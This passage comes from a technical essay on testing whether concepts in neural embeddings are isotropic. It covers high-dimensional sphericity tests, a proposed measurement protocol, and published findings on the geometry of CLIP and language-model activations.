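Ledoit and Wolf's result assumes a normal distribution. Wang and Yao showed that when the coordinates are independent but have heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected value of nU − d rises above 1. When they sampled isotropic data from a skewed, heavier-tailed distribution, with 64 examples in 48 dimensions, the uncorrected test rejected isotropy 20% of the time instead of 5%.

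Chen, Zhang and Zhong (2010), in *Tests for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, developed a version that doesn't assume normality and allows the number of dimensions to grow much faster than the number of examples. They estimate tr Σ and tr Σ², where Σ is the true covariance, by averaging over distinct examples, as Chun and colleagues later did for the participation ratio. If T₁ and T₂ are these estimates, the statistic is

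Uₙ = d T₂/T₁² − 1.

The calculation never pairs an example with itself, so there is no d/n to subtract. For an isotropic concept, nUₙ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so we reject isotropy at the 5% level if ½nUₙ ≥ 1.645.

Chen and colleagues' test still assumes that each example is a linear mixture of sources that behave almost as if they were independent. Activations can violate this if some examples lie much further from the concept's mean than others in every direction. Li and Yao give an example that mixes two round normal distributions with the same mean. A quarter of the points come from one with variance 2.5, and the rest come from one with variance 0.5. The combined covariance is the identity, but with 1,000 examples in 500 dimensions, the sample eigenvalues range from 0.058 to 4.07, compared with 0.086 to 2.91 under the Marchenko–Pastur law. Li and Yao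 show that John's test fails on such mixtures.

Zou, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Multivariate sign-based high-dimensional tests for sphericity*, tried Chen and colleagues' test on a similar mixture and on a heavy-tailed distribution. The test rejected isotropy for 12–16% of isotropic samples instead of 5%, and the rate didn't fall with larger samples. Zou and colleagues' own test divides each centred example by its length and uses only the directions. On the same data, it wrongly rejected isotropy 4–7% of the time. It includes a necessary correction for error in the estimated centre. An older test of this kind, which lacks the correction, rejected isotropy for every isotropic sample of 40 examples in 642 dimensions.

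Cornet and colleagues' assumption concerns the covariance, so a concept that violates it might still pass a test of directions. This can happen when a few very distant examples along one axis greatly increase the variance there, but the directions of the other examples are evenly spread. Tyler's estimator, which *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* covers, also estimates a cloud's shape from directions alone, but in practice it requires more examples than dimensions.

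### Why exact isotropy is the wrong null hypothesis

With enough data, a sphericity test will reject isotropy for almost any real concept. Chen and colleagues' test has about an even chance of rejecting it when the true value of U is 3.3/n. For 1,300 examples, that value is 0.0025, which corresponds to eigenvalues that typically differ from their average by 5%. If half the eigenvalues are 5% above the average and half are 5% below it, the difference of means loses at most 0.25% of the best squared separation. With 10,000 examples, the test would detect differences of less than 2%. Nested concepts, such as dogs and their breeds, already make exact isotropy implausible, so we learn little from rejecting it.

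The size of the test statistic doesn't measure practical importance, because it also depends on the number of examples. For a concept with a true participation ratio of 100 in 768 dimensions, the statistic would be around 1,700 with 500 examples and 4,300 with 1,300, although the concept's shape is the same.

A more useful quantity is the share of the squared separation that an analyst loses by using the difference of means instead of the discriminant direction. The condition number sets only an upper limit on this loss, but labelled examples make it possible to measure the loss directly. The analyst estimates both directions from one set of examples, projects a separate set onto each, and computes

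loss = 1 − (separation along the difference of means)² / (separation along the discriminant direction)².

The separate set is necessary because the discriminant direction can fit chance patterns in the examples used to estimate it. But testing on new examples biases the comparison towards the difference of means. For two round, normally distributed concepts with 1,300 examples each in 768 dimensions, inverting the estimated covariance would give a direction with about 70% of the best possible squared separation, even if the means were known exactly. With 500 examples each, it would give about 23%.

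These percentages don't depend on the shape of the clouds, as long as the clouds are normal and have the same covariance. So if the two directions performed equally well with 1,300 examples per concept, the difference of means would also have only about 70% of the best squared separation, and the clouds could still be substantially anisotropic.

Variation in the examples' distances from their concept's mean distorts the standard tests. To allow for this, the analyst can compare the result with a matched null, which is artificial data that share chosen properties of the real data but lack the property under test. Here, the null should keep each concept's mean, its number of examples and each example's distance from the mean, but replace the direction from the mean to each example with a random one. This makes each concept's cloud round while preserving the variation in distance. The analyst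 runs the whole procedure on many such copies and compares the results with those from the real activations. Randomly rotating the whole dataset, or generating data with the same covariance, would not work as a null for isotropy because both preserve the eigenvalues.

### A protocol

The following protocol combines these methods but does not come from a published study. It examines the covariance within concepts at the layer whose activations the method under test uses.

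1. Choose labelled concepts at a stated level, such as dogs or breeds of dog, and check the labels. Even rare errors can distort the covariance. Suppose that a round concept has a standard deviation of 1 and that 2% of its supposed examples belong to another concept whose mean is 10 units away. The variance along the line between the means would then be about 3 instead of 1.

2. Collect examples from independent contexts. For language models, this means taking one token per document where possible, because neighbouring tokens share a topic and much of their context. If 1,300 tokens came from 65 documents and all the tokens in a document had the same activation, they would provide only 65 independent examples. A round concept would then have a participation ratio of about 60. For images, remove near-duplicates and frames from the same video.

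3. Subtract each concept's own mean and compute its covariance separately, without shrinkage. Use a random sample of the concept's examples, not the nearest neighbours of one activation.

4. Split the examples into two halves and use them to estimate U and the participation ratio without the small-sample bias. Find each concept's longest and shortest axes in one half and measure the variance along them in the other. Keep all the tokens from a document in the same half, then repeat the procedure with several random splits.

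5. Run the same calculations on isotropic copies with the same sample size and the same distances from the mean. Report where the real concept falls among the copies, along with its estimated participation ratio. If there are 100 concepts, about five will fall outside the middle 95% of their copies by chance, even if all of them are isotropic.

6. Test whether the concepts share a shape. Average the within-concept covariances from one half of the data, whiten the other half with the result, and repeat steps 4 and 5 on each whitened concept. The halves must be separate, because whitening a concept with its own sample covariance would make it look perfectly round whenever that covariance is invertible. The comparison copies should have a common shape and go through the same whitening step, since errors in the average covariance make even these concepts look uneven.

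7. Compare the difference of means with the discriminant direction, using the same labels for both. Estimate the directions on one part of the data, use a second part to choose how much shrinkage to apply to the discriminant direction, and measure the separation on a third. Include two versions of the discriminant direction, one that uses the average covariance of all the concepts and one that uses only the covariances of the pair in question. Repeat the comparison on the isotropic copies.

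The average covariance in steps 6 and 7 is much easier to estimate than the covariance of a single pair. With 100 classes of 500 images each and a common covariance, a direction based on the average would achieve more than 98% of the best possible squared separation, compared with 23% for a direction based on only two classes. But if the concepts have different shapes, the average may be the wrong correction for many pairs.

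There is also a way to compare two shapes without inverting a matrix. For concepts with covariances S₁ and S₂, the ratio

tr(S₁S₂) / √(tr(S₁²) tr(S₂²))

is 1 only if one covariance is a multiple of the other. It is 1 for clouds with variances (9, 1) and (18, 2), but 0.22 for (9, 1) and (1, 9). The two traces in the denominator need the correction for small samples, and the ratio depends mostly on the long axes. *High dimensional proportionality test of two covariance matrices* develops a formal test of the same hypothesis for gene-expression data.

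### What the outcomes would mean

The protocol can distinguish three versions of the hypothesis, and the table shows which results would support, weaken or refute each. The cut-offs of 5% and 25% are a matter of judgement. They refer to the loss of squared separation after allowing for the results on isotropic copies. For two concepts that the best linear detector tells apart with 97.7% accuracy, a loss of 5% would lower accuracy to 97.4%, and a loss of 25% to 95.8%.

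| Version | Would support it | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact isotropy | Every concept resembles its isotropic copies, even with thousands of examples | More concepts than expected fall just outside the range of their copies | A well-sampled concept falls clearly outside the range in repeated samples |
| Approximate isotropy | Participation ratios are close to the number of dimensions, and nearly all pairs lose less than 5% | Typical losses are between 5% and 25%, or losses are small but the clouds are elongated | Most pairs lose more than 25% |
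| Common shape | After whitening, concepts look as round as the copies with a common shape, and the average correction works as well as separate ones | Only related concepts, such as different animals, share a shape | Whitened concepts are clearly elongated along different axes, and separate corrections work better |

Small losses in the supervised comparison don't show that concepts are isotropic, because the differences between the labelled concepts may lie along the clouds' axes. A low participation ratio would count against isotropy even if that comparison showed no loss.

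Failing to reject isotropy is weak evidence for it when the sample is small. In Ledoit and Wolf's simulation with 17 examples, the test failed to detect the anisotropy 76% of the time. The analyst can check for this problem by stretching the isotropic copies by a known amount and measuring how often the procedure detects the change. If it usually fails to detect a distortion large enough to reduce the squared separation by 25%, the data can't show whether the concept is approximately isotropic.

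The tests would help most in choosing a method if they clearly rejected approximate isotropy but supported a common shape. One whitening matrix would then be enough for all the tested concepts. If the tests rejected both, an unsupervised method would have to estimate a separate correction for each pair without knowing which examples belong to which concept.

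## What has been measured in CLIP

Most published measurements of CLIP describe the distribution of all image or caption embeddings together. That distribution is elongated, and whitening doesn't make it spherically symmetric, but both results could occur even if each concept were isotropic, because concepts can have different means. There is less evidence about the spread within each concept, and it comes mainly from classifiers that estimate how image embeddings vary within labelled classes.

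### Images and captions form separate ellipsoids

*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) studied the 512-dimensional vectors that ViT-B/32 computes for MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. It used the vectors after they are projected into the space that images and captions share, but before CLIP rescales them to length 1. Cornet and colleagues took their activations before the projection, so those activations may form a cloud with a different shape.

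CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its embedding space, even though its training pulls each image towards its caption. Researchers call the distance between these regions the modality gap. Levi and Gilboa found nine coordinates that act almost as tags for "image" or "caption". A linear classifier that used only two of them separated images from captions with 100% accuracy.

Both clouds are elongated. In a round cloud, all 512 coordinates would have the same variance, but here some have much larger variances than the rest. With 5,000 images, the sampling error in a variance is about 2% for normally distributed data, which is too small to explain these differences.

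Levi and Gilboa also conclude that the ellipsoids are tilted, with axes that don't line up with the coordinates. For each coordinate, they add up the absolute covariances with all the other coordinates and divide by the coordinate's own variance. They compare this ratio with 1, which is too low a reference value for a sample of this size. Sampling error alone would give a ratio of about 5.8 for 5,000 points from a perfectly round normal cloud in 512 dimensions. A tilt is still likely, since nothing in training forces the main axes to line up with the coordinates.

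Both clouds are also shifted away from the origin. The length of the mean vector is 0.94 times the cloud's spread (the square root of its total variance) for images and 1.03 times for captions. By the earlier formula for the average cosine, two random images should have a cosine of about 0.47, and two random captions about 0.51. These values reflect only the clouds' positions, which don't affect a method based on differences.

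The modality gap would affect such a method if the dataset mixed images and captions. With equal numbers of each, about half of the random pairs would contain one image and one caption, and their differences would include the gap. The gap would also add a quarter of the squared distance between the image and caption means to the combined data's variance along the line joining them. Anyone testing isotropy in the shared space should therefore analyse images and captions separately.

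Levi and Gilboa think the shift helps CLIP cope with false negatives, which are captions that fit an image but that training treats as mismatches. Common subjects produce more of these, and the network can reduce the resulting loss by placing those subjects near the direction of the mean, where they are moderately similar to everything. To test this, they moved the image cloud along the line through its mean and the origin. Moving it towards the origin reduced the loss for images that CLIP matched correctly and increased it for the others, and the total loss was lowest close to the cloud's actual position. They also argue that the gap between images and captions helps match the distribution of how typical the images are to that of the captions. This explains the clouds' positions but not their shape, since a round cloud could be in the same place.

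"Image" and "caption" are very broad concepts, and neither is isotropic. But the shape of a whole cloud is weak evidence about the shapes of the narrower concepts inside it, such as "dog".

### Whitening does not make the cloud spherical

Whitening gives the whole cloud an identity covariance by construction, but it doesn't guarantee spherical symmetry. In *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions* (2025), Roy Betser and colleagues argued that whitened CLIP vectors are close to a standard normal distribution, which is spherically symmetric. If so, the squared length of a whitened vector would measure how improbable its image or caption is.

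Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, closely reproduced most of the published figures using ViT-L/14 and 5,000 image–caption pairs from MS-COCO, but found that most of the whitened coordinates are not normally distributed. The original analysis had split the data into 20 groups of 250 and tested each of the 768 whitened coordinates for normality. With these groups, 98.3% of the image coordinates and 90.1% of the caption coordinates passed the Anderson–Darling test. When Ahnouch and Elaachak tested all 5,000 items as a single group, only 26.4% and 2.6% passed, compared with 96.4% for normally distributed data. The groups of 250 had been too small for the test to detect the departure from normality.

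Even if every coordinate had passed, the cloud might not have been spherical. Suppose the first coordinate of a point is normally distributed with mean zero, and a coin toss decides whether the second equals the first or its negative. Both coordinates are then exactly normal and uncorrelated, with the same variance, but every point lies on one of two diagonal lines.

In high dimensions, whitened coordinates also tend to look normal because each is a weighted sum of many numbers, and such sums are often nearly normal whatever the distribution of the whole vector. For example, suppose that half the images have a variance of 0.5 in each of 768 directions and the other half have a variance of 1.5. Each coordinate then has 0.75 excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is 0 for a normal distribution. By Ahnouch and Elaachak's calculation, a group of 250 typically passes the test unless the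 excess kurtosis exceeds about 0.93, so these coordinates would typically pass. But half the vectors have lengths close to 20 and half have lengths close to 34, whereas in a standard normal distribution almost all the lengths would be between 26 and 30.

The lengths of real whitened vectors vary much more than they would under a standard normal distribution in 768 dimensions. Their standard deviation was 3.9 for images, instead of 0.7. The original paper reported close agreement with theory, but Ahnouch and Elaachak show that its calculation guaranteed agreement for any distribution. Whitening a sample with its own covariance forces the average squared length to be 768, so the square of the mean length plus the variance of the lengths must also equal 768. The original paper calculated its "theoretical" standard deviation from the measured mean, so the result had to match the measured standard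 deviation.

For a fairer comparison, Ahnouch and Elaachak generated two artificial datasets with the same mean and covariance as the real vectors. One was normally distributed. The other was spherical after whitening, with the same distribution of lengths as the real vectors but random directions. They estimated the whitening from one half of each dataset and measured the other half. The table shows the results for images.

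| Measurement after whitening | CLIP images | Normal copy | Spherical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of length | 5.99 | 1.02 | 4.78 |
| Excess kurtosis, along the cloud's main axes | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Excess kurtosis, along the encoder's own axes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between length and alignment with the longest axis | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a spherical distribution, kurtosis is the same along every set of axes, and a vector's length is unrelated to its direction. The spherical copy behaves this way, but the real images don't. Ahnouch and Elaachak found similar results for all six encoders they tested. Lengths varied 5.9 to 7.6 times as much as in a normal copy. Four encoders were versions of CLIP. The others were SigLIP, which learns from images and text with a different objective, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

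### What the whole cloud implies about concepts

These results are compatible with isotropic concepts, since a cloud made of round clusters would not be spherical as a whole. But some of the same measurements limit how far the hypothesis could hold.

For ViT-L/14, Ahnouch and Elaachak report an effective rank of 95 out of 768. The 95 leading directions carry 66% of the variance of the image cloud, so their average variance is about 14 times that of the other 673 directions. As explained earlier, if every concept is isotropic, the average variance within concepts can't exceed the smallest eigenvalue of the whole cloud, which is at most the average over those 673 directions. Variation within concepts could then account for at most 39% of the total variance. This rules out exact isotropy for any set of concepts so broad that most of the variation among images lies within them, though narrow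 concepts could still be isotropic.

Evidence from the low-variance directions is more indirect. Ahnouch and Elaachak explain the variable lengths with a model in which each image has its own scale of scatter in these directions. They estimate that this scale, measured as a variance, typically differs from its average by 37% for images in ViT-L/14. Round concepts of different sizes would produce such variation, but then an image with a large scatter in one half of the low-variance directions should have an equally large scatter in the other half. The estimated correlation between the halves was 0.79 for ViT-L/14 and 0.42 for ViT-B/32, compared with 0.96 for DINOv2. At least in ViT-B/32, images therefore seem to differ in the shape of their scatter as well as its size. This would count against both round concepts and a common shape. However, the means of narrow concepts might also differ in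 these directions, which would lower the correlation even if the concepts were round.

Ahnouch and Elaachak's comparison of six image collections comes closest to measuring the spectrum of a single concept. In CLIP ViT-B/32, SVHN, a collection of photographs of digits in house numbers, had an effective rank of only 9 out of 512. Sample size doesn't explain this low rank, because each sample had 2,500 images, and that many drawn from a perfectly isotropic distribution would have a participation ratio of about 425. "Photograph of a house number" is therefore a strongly anisotropic concept in CLIP. Each digit could still be isotropic on its own, because the means of ten digits can differ in up to nine directions. That would require nearly all the variance to lie between digits, with very little left for differences in colour, lighting and lettering among photographs of the same digit.

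CLIP's objective uses only cosines, so multiplying each vector by its own positive number doesn't change the loss. Ahnouch and Elaachak demonstrated this on a random batch, where random factors raised the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths from 0.67 to 140.4 without changing any printed digit of the loss. A concept's covariance before the final rescaling therefore depends partly on lengths that the objective doesn't control.

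### A mixture of round components

If one normal distribution fits poorly, a natural alternative is a mixture of many clusters. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, whiten the whole cloud, rescale each vector to length 1 and fit a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions, which are the counterpart of round normal clusters on the surface of a sphere. The density of each component is proportional to

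exp(κ μ · u),

where u is a whitened and rescaled vector, μ is the component's mean direction and κ sets how tightly the component is concentrated. The density depends only on the angle between u and μ, so it falls off equally in every direction away from the mean.

The mixture describes the data better than a single normal distribution for some purposes. Yu and colleagues tested whether each model could distinguish MS-COCO images from images of other kinds of object. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the MS-COCO images, 68% of the other images were wrongly accepted using the single normal distribution and 48% using the mixture. The mixture also showed less bias against captions about rare subjects. Yu and colleagues then used its components to describe images in words. These descriptions matched human captions slightly better than those of the best competing method, scoring 0.673 against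 0.655.

These results support the idea that the cloud consists of many clusters, but they don't show that the clusters are round. The formula makes the components round, and the main experiments don't compare them with components that could be elongated. Several round components can also cover one elongated concept, as k-means can when it has many clusters. With 500 components and 5,000 images, each component would have only ten images on average, far too few to estimate a shape in hundreds of dimensions.

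Taken literally, the model conflicts with isotropy in the original coordinates. If a concept is round after whitening, its original covariance must have the same shape as the covariance of the whole cloud, which is elongated. The model is closer to the common-shape hypothesis, with all concepts sharing the shape of the whole cloud.

### A test based on random rotations

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test for whether CLIP's vectors favour particular directions.

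1. Find the main axes of the cloud with a singular value decomposition. Describe each image by its coordinates along the leading axes, rescaled so that every axis has the same overall size. Leave out the first axis, which mostly reflects the mean.

2. Compute two statistics. One is the average absolute excess kurtosis along the axes. The other comes from Varimax, a procedure that rotates the axes so that, as far as possible, each image has a few large coordinates and many close to zero.

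3. Create artificial data by giving each image's vector its own random rotation. This preserves the vector's length but makes its direction random.

4. Repeat step 3 many times and see how often the artificial data give values as extreme as the real ones.

For ImageNet photographs, both statistics were far outside the range of the artificial data. Zhao and colleagues also ran the test on two controls and found no structure in either. Random vectors gave p-values of 0.55 for kurtosis and 0.60 for Varimax, and CLIP's vectors for images of random noise gave 0.62 and 0.81.

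The test provides little information about isotropy, because step 1 deliberately removes differences in variance. Zhao and colleagues explain that without this step, a cloud with no meaningful structure could appear to favour certain directions just because it was elongated. A normally distributed cloud that is a hundred times as wide in one direction as in another should therefore pass the test.

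Conversely, the test can reject a cloud made entirely of round clusters. Zhao and colleagues give the example of two equally common normal clusters with identity covariance and means on opposite sides of the origin. The mixture isn't round even though each cluster is, because it is distributed differently along the line through the two means than at right angles to it. The difference can be large, as in the earlier mixture of two round clusters containing 10% and 90% of the inputs, where the excess kurtosis is about 4.1 along the line between the means and 0 at right angles to it. The ImageNet result is therefore what one would expect whether CLIP represented each concept as a round cluster or as an elongated one.

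Only the noise-image control in this experiment uses a single homogeneous kind of image. After the axes were rescaled, the vectors for these images were indistinguishable from a rotationally symmetric cloud. This suggests that their original cloud is close to an ellipsoid with no clusters inside it, but the rescaling hides how elongated the ellipsoid is.

The directions that Varimax finds can be useful whether or not concepts are isotropic. Zhao and colleagues tested CLIP on a set of bird photographs in which the background misleads it. When they removed the directions associated with backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-affected group of photographs rose from 38.1% to 60.7%.

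### Scatter within classes

The most relevant evidence comes from a method for adapting CLIP to a new classification task with a few labelled images per class. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-Free CLIP-Based Adaptation*, apply Gaussian discriminant analysis to CLIP's image vectors. Later work calls the method GDA-CLIP. It is a form of linear discriminant analysis, so all the classes share one covariance Σ. If class i has mean μᵢ, the score of an image x for that class is

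μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μᵢᵀΣ⁻¹μᵢ,

plus a constant when all classes are equally common. The direction that separates two classes is therefore Fisher's direction.

Wang and colleagues estimate Σ, the average covariance within classes, by subtracting each class's mean from its image embeddings and pooling the differences. Because there are few images, they stabilise the estimate by adding a multiple of the identity. They then add the resulting scores to CLIP's scores for matching the image to the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

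With 16 labelled images per class and CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the method averaged 76.1% accuracy on 11 datasets, compared with 58.8% for CLIP's text-based classifier alone and 73.2% for the best earlier method that needed no training. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the covariance, since the text-based classifier doesn't use those images and the earlier method differs in several ways.

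Wang and colleagues compared six ways of estimating the inverse covariance on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs with ten classes. With 16 images per class, accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 86.1%. The estimator they chose was the most accurate, and Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage reached 84.3%. The choice of estimator therefore matters a great deal, but the comparison doesn't include the identity matrix or a separate covariance for each class.

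*LE-GDA* (Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues, 2026) fits the same kind of classifier to several layers of CLIP's image encoder and combines the scores. With 16 images per class, this raised average accuracy over 11 datasets and four encoders from 78.0% for GDA-CLIP to 79.5%. The gain comes from using more layers. Maniamfu and colleagues also tested Proto-Adapter, which represents each class by its average vector and estimates no covariance. They used the same images and encoders as for GDA-CLIP, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives the accuracy of Proto-Adapter and GDA-CLIP, averaged over the four encoders.

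| Dataset | Proto-Adapter, means only | GDA-CLIP, means and shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 31.7% | 42.2% |
| Satellite photographs | 74.8% | 84.9% |
| Car models | 74.6% | 79.0% |
| Textures | 65.7% | 69.0% |
| ImageNet | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Food | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| All 11 datasets | 74.7% | 78.0% |

GDA-CLIP was more accurate on all 11 datasets. If classes were isotropic, estimating a covariance would only add noise, so these results suggest that the scatter within classes is uneven enough to affect accuracy. The advantage was about ten percentage points on aircraft and satellite photographs. Wang and colleagues, who saw large gains on the same two datasets, suggest that covariance is especially important there because the images are unusual. On food and everyday objects, the advantage was less than half a point. CLIP's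 text-based classifier already reaches 81% and 90% on those datasets, which leaves less room for improvement, so the small advantage doesn't show that their classes are isotropic.

The two methods still differ in how they turn an image's similarity to a class mean into a score before adding the text-based scores, and each has its own settings to tune. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from these choices. Cornet and colleagues' comparison with discriminant analysis on CLIP points to the same conclusion but has a similar problem, because only one of the two methods used labels.

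Maniamfu and colleagues do use the identity matrix when there is only one labelled image per class. Each image is then its own class mean, so they can't estimate a covariance or compare the identity matrix with one.

With more images, their version of GDA-CLIP adds λ times the average variance to every direction. It tries 12 values of λ between 0.00000001 and 100 and keeps the one with the best accuracy on separate validation images. At λ = 100, the covariance is almost a multiple of the identity. A direction with ten times the average variance, for example, would be treated as only about 9% more variable than an average direction. The search can therefore select near-isotropy for any dataset where it works best, so the chosen values of λ would be informative about the shape of the classes, although a large λ could just mean that the covariance estimate was noisy.

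### Do classes share a shape?

GDA-CLIP's success doesn't establish the common-shape hypothesis, even though the method uses one covariance for every class. Wang and colleagues suggest that when some classes have many images and others have few, a shared covariance lets the classifier apply what it learns about scatter in common classes to rare ones. On a version of ImageNet with this imbalance, GDA-CLIP's accuracy on classes with fewer than 20 images was 54.4%, compared with 52.8% for the text-based classifier. On a similarly imbalanced collection of photographs of places, it was 35.8%, compared with 37.9%. We can't tell from these results whether the shared covariance suited the rare classes, because the method also uses class means estimated from very few images.

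A shared covariance can work well even if classes have different shapes, because separate covariances estimated from only 16 images per class would be extremely noisy. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also use a shared covariance to predict when CLIP will be wrong, in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. Their equations give each class its own covariance, but their implementation uses a single matrix for all classes, which they describe as a simplification.

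Maniamfu and colleagues tested a different way of giving classes more structure, allowing each class several means, with one covariance shared by all of them. This would suit a class made up of distinct subgroups. Two means per class lowered their method's average accuracy by 0.1 points, and 16 means lowered it by 2.1 points. These results don't support the existence of subgroups, but they can't rule them out, because with 16 images per class, 16 means leave about one image for each. The experiment also doesn't test whether the classes differ in shape.

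None of the main experiments in these three papers changes only the covariance, so none isolates the effect of using a shared covariance instead of the identity matrix or a separate covariance for each class.

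## What has been measured in language models

The activations of language models form an elongated cloud, and researchers have long argued about the cause. They have paid less attention to how activations scatter within a single concept. The best evidence comes from statistical models that fit a separate shape to each small region of activation space, and from sets of activations that share one word or one character trait. Both suggest that this scatter is very uneven across directions.

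### Why the whole cloud is elongated

The debate began in 2019, when Ethayarajh found high average cosines between the vectors of randomly chosen words. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this similarity to a few dominant coordinates. Such coordinates can also distort measures based on covariance, such as the participation ratio. If one of 768 coordinates has 90% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.2. Without that coordinate, the ratio would be 767.

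Rudman and colleagues used IsoScore, a measure of isotropy based on covariance, on token activations from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. By their rule of thumb, GPT and GPT-2 use less than one dimension evenly. IsoScore showed no significant decline in isotropy in later layers, although less accurate measures had suggested one.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether this anisotropy is inevitable. Godey and colleagues argued in 2024 that it may be inherent to attention, while Machina and Mercer argued the same year that it isn't inherent to transformers. Other researchers attribute it to the training objective or to the effect of rare tokens on training.

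Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give a more recent account in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, which combines token frequency with the geometry of learning. They tracked the starting vector that a model looks up for each token across training checkpoints after the early warm-up phase. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of common tokens stayed closer to their average position than those of rare tokens. The correlation between log token frequency and mean distance from that position was about −0.5. In EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, it was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

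Bernas and colleagues connect this to curvature. They assume that, within a small neighbourhood, token vectors lie near a smooth curved surface with few dimensions. If two points are a distance r apart along the surface, the straight-line distance t between them is given approximately by

t² = r² − κr⁴/12,

where κ measures the curvature. With κ = 1, curvature reduces the squared distance by 8% when r is 1 but by only 0.08% when r is 0.1. Vectors that stay close to their average position therefore reveal little of the curvature, much as a town looks flat on a round planet. They seem to vary only along the few directions in which the surface runs at that point, its tangent directions.

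Training seems to amplify the variation in activations along these directions. Bernas and colleagues estimated the tangent directions from activations at several stages of training and compared them with the gradients, which determine how training changes the model. The gradients were unusually large along the tangent directions, which also accounted for more of the gradients' anisotropy than control directions did. These results don't show that token frequency starts the process.

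The frequency results describe one token's starting vector at different moments of training, before the model has taken any context into account, so they don't show the shape of a concept. They also measure only distance from the average, so the correlation could be the same if every token's cloud were round and common tokens had smaller clouds.

Clusters normally make the whole cloud anisotropic, even without any of these mechanisms. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, argue that strict isotropy, as measured by IsoScore, requires that there be no clusters at all. That is too strong for a measure based only on covariance, because the means of 769 or more round clusters could happen to be spread evenly in all 768 dimensions, though this would be a remarkable coincidence.

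### The claim that clusters are isotropic

Clusters could make a model's activations anisotropic as a whole even if each cluster is isotropic. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that the activations of models such as BERT are isotropic once one accounts for their clusters. Later papers often cite the paper as evidence that language models are "locally isotropic".

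Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) point out in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* that the evidence depends on cosine similarity. Subtracting a cluster's mean brings the average cosine close to zero whatever the cluster's shape. Without that subtraction, the average depends mostly on how far the cluster is from the origin. Neither average can show that a cluster has equal variance in every direction.

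Cai and colleagues also found low-dimensional manifolds (surfaces with few dimensions), which count against an isotropic covariance. If a cluster lies on a flat ten-dimensional surface in a 768-dimensional space, it has no variance in the other 758 directions, and its participation ratio is at most 10. A curved surface can extend into more directions, but its variance would rarely be equal across them.

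Rajaee and Pilehvar grouped activations with k-means, subtracted each cluster's mean and measured isotropy with the partition score. They found that the clusters were almost isotropic in BERT and RoBERTa but far from isotropic in GPT-2. For each main axis of the cloud, the partition score averages the exponential of the activations' projections onto that axis. It then divides the smallest average by the largest, so a perfectly isotropic cloud scores 1.

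Rudman and colleagues warn that this score is close to 1 for data with a mean of zero. It also depends on the size of the cloud. For a normal cloud centred at the origin, the score is

exp(−½(λ_max − λ_min)),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. A cloud with variances 9 and 1 scores 0.02. Shrinking it to a tenth of its width changes the variances to 0.09 and 0.01 and raises the score to 0.96, although the shape is the same. BERT's clusters might therefore have scored higher than GPT-2's because they were smaller, not because they were rounder.

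Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that the clusters don't necessarily share the same longest axes. Removing each cluster's own longest axes made the space more isotropic than removing those of the whole cloud, even when they removed fewer axes. Such differences are evidence against the common-shape hypothesis only if they exceed chance, because samples from round clusters would also have different longest axes. The differences here are probably not all chance, because the axes of different clusters encoded different linguistic information.

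### A model with a shape for each region

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a statistical model that allows each region of activation space to have its own shape. This is a mixture of factor analyzers, which describes an activation x in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε.

Here μ_k is the region's centre, and the columns of the matrix W_k are directions in which activations in that region vary. The entries of z are independent normal variables with variance 1, which determine how far the activation moves along each direction. The last term, ε, is independent noise in each coordinate. The covariance of region k is

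C_k = W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ,

where Ψ is the diagonal covariance of the noise, which is the same for all regions. A region is round if W_k is zero and Ψ is a multiple of the identity.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these mixtures on residual-stream activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. They used K-means to set the initial centres, then gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions and noise to maximise the likelihood of the data.

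The model is built on the assumption that most of the structured variation within a region lies along a few directions, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that regions are elongated. A mixture of round normal clusters with the same number of regions would be a useful comparison. An appendix reports something close to this, the errors from reconstructing held-out activations from the nearest k-means centre alone. The table compares these errors with those of the full mixture, and its last column gives the reduction in squared error.

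| Model and layer | Regions | Error, k-means centres | Error, mixture | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1,000 | 1.530 | 1.098 | 28% |
| Gemma, layer 6 | 32,000 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 28% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 1,000 | 7.629 | 5.430 | 29% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 32,000 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 25% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 1,000 | 0.086 | 0.064 | 26% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 32,000 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 32% |

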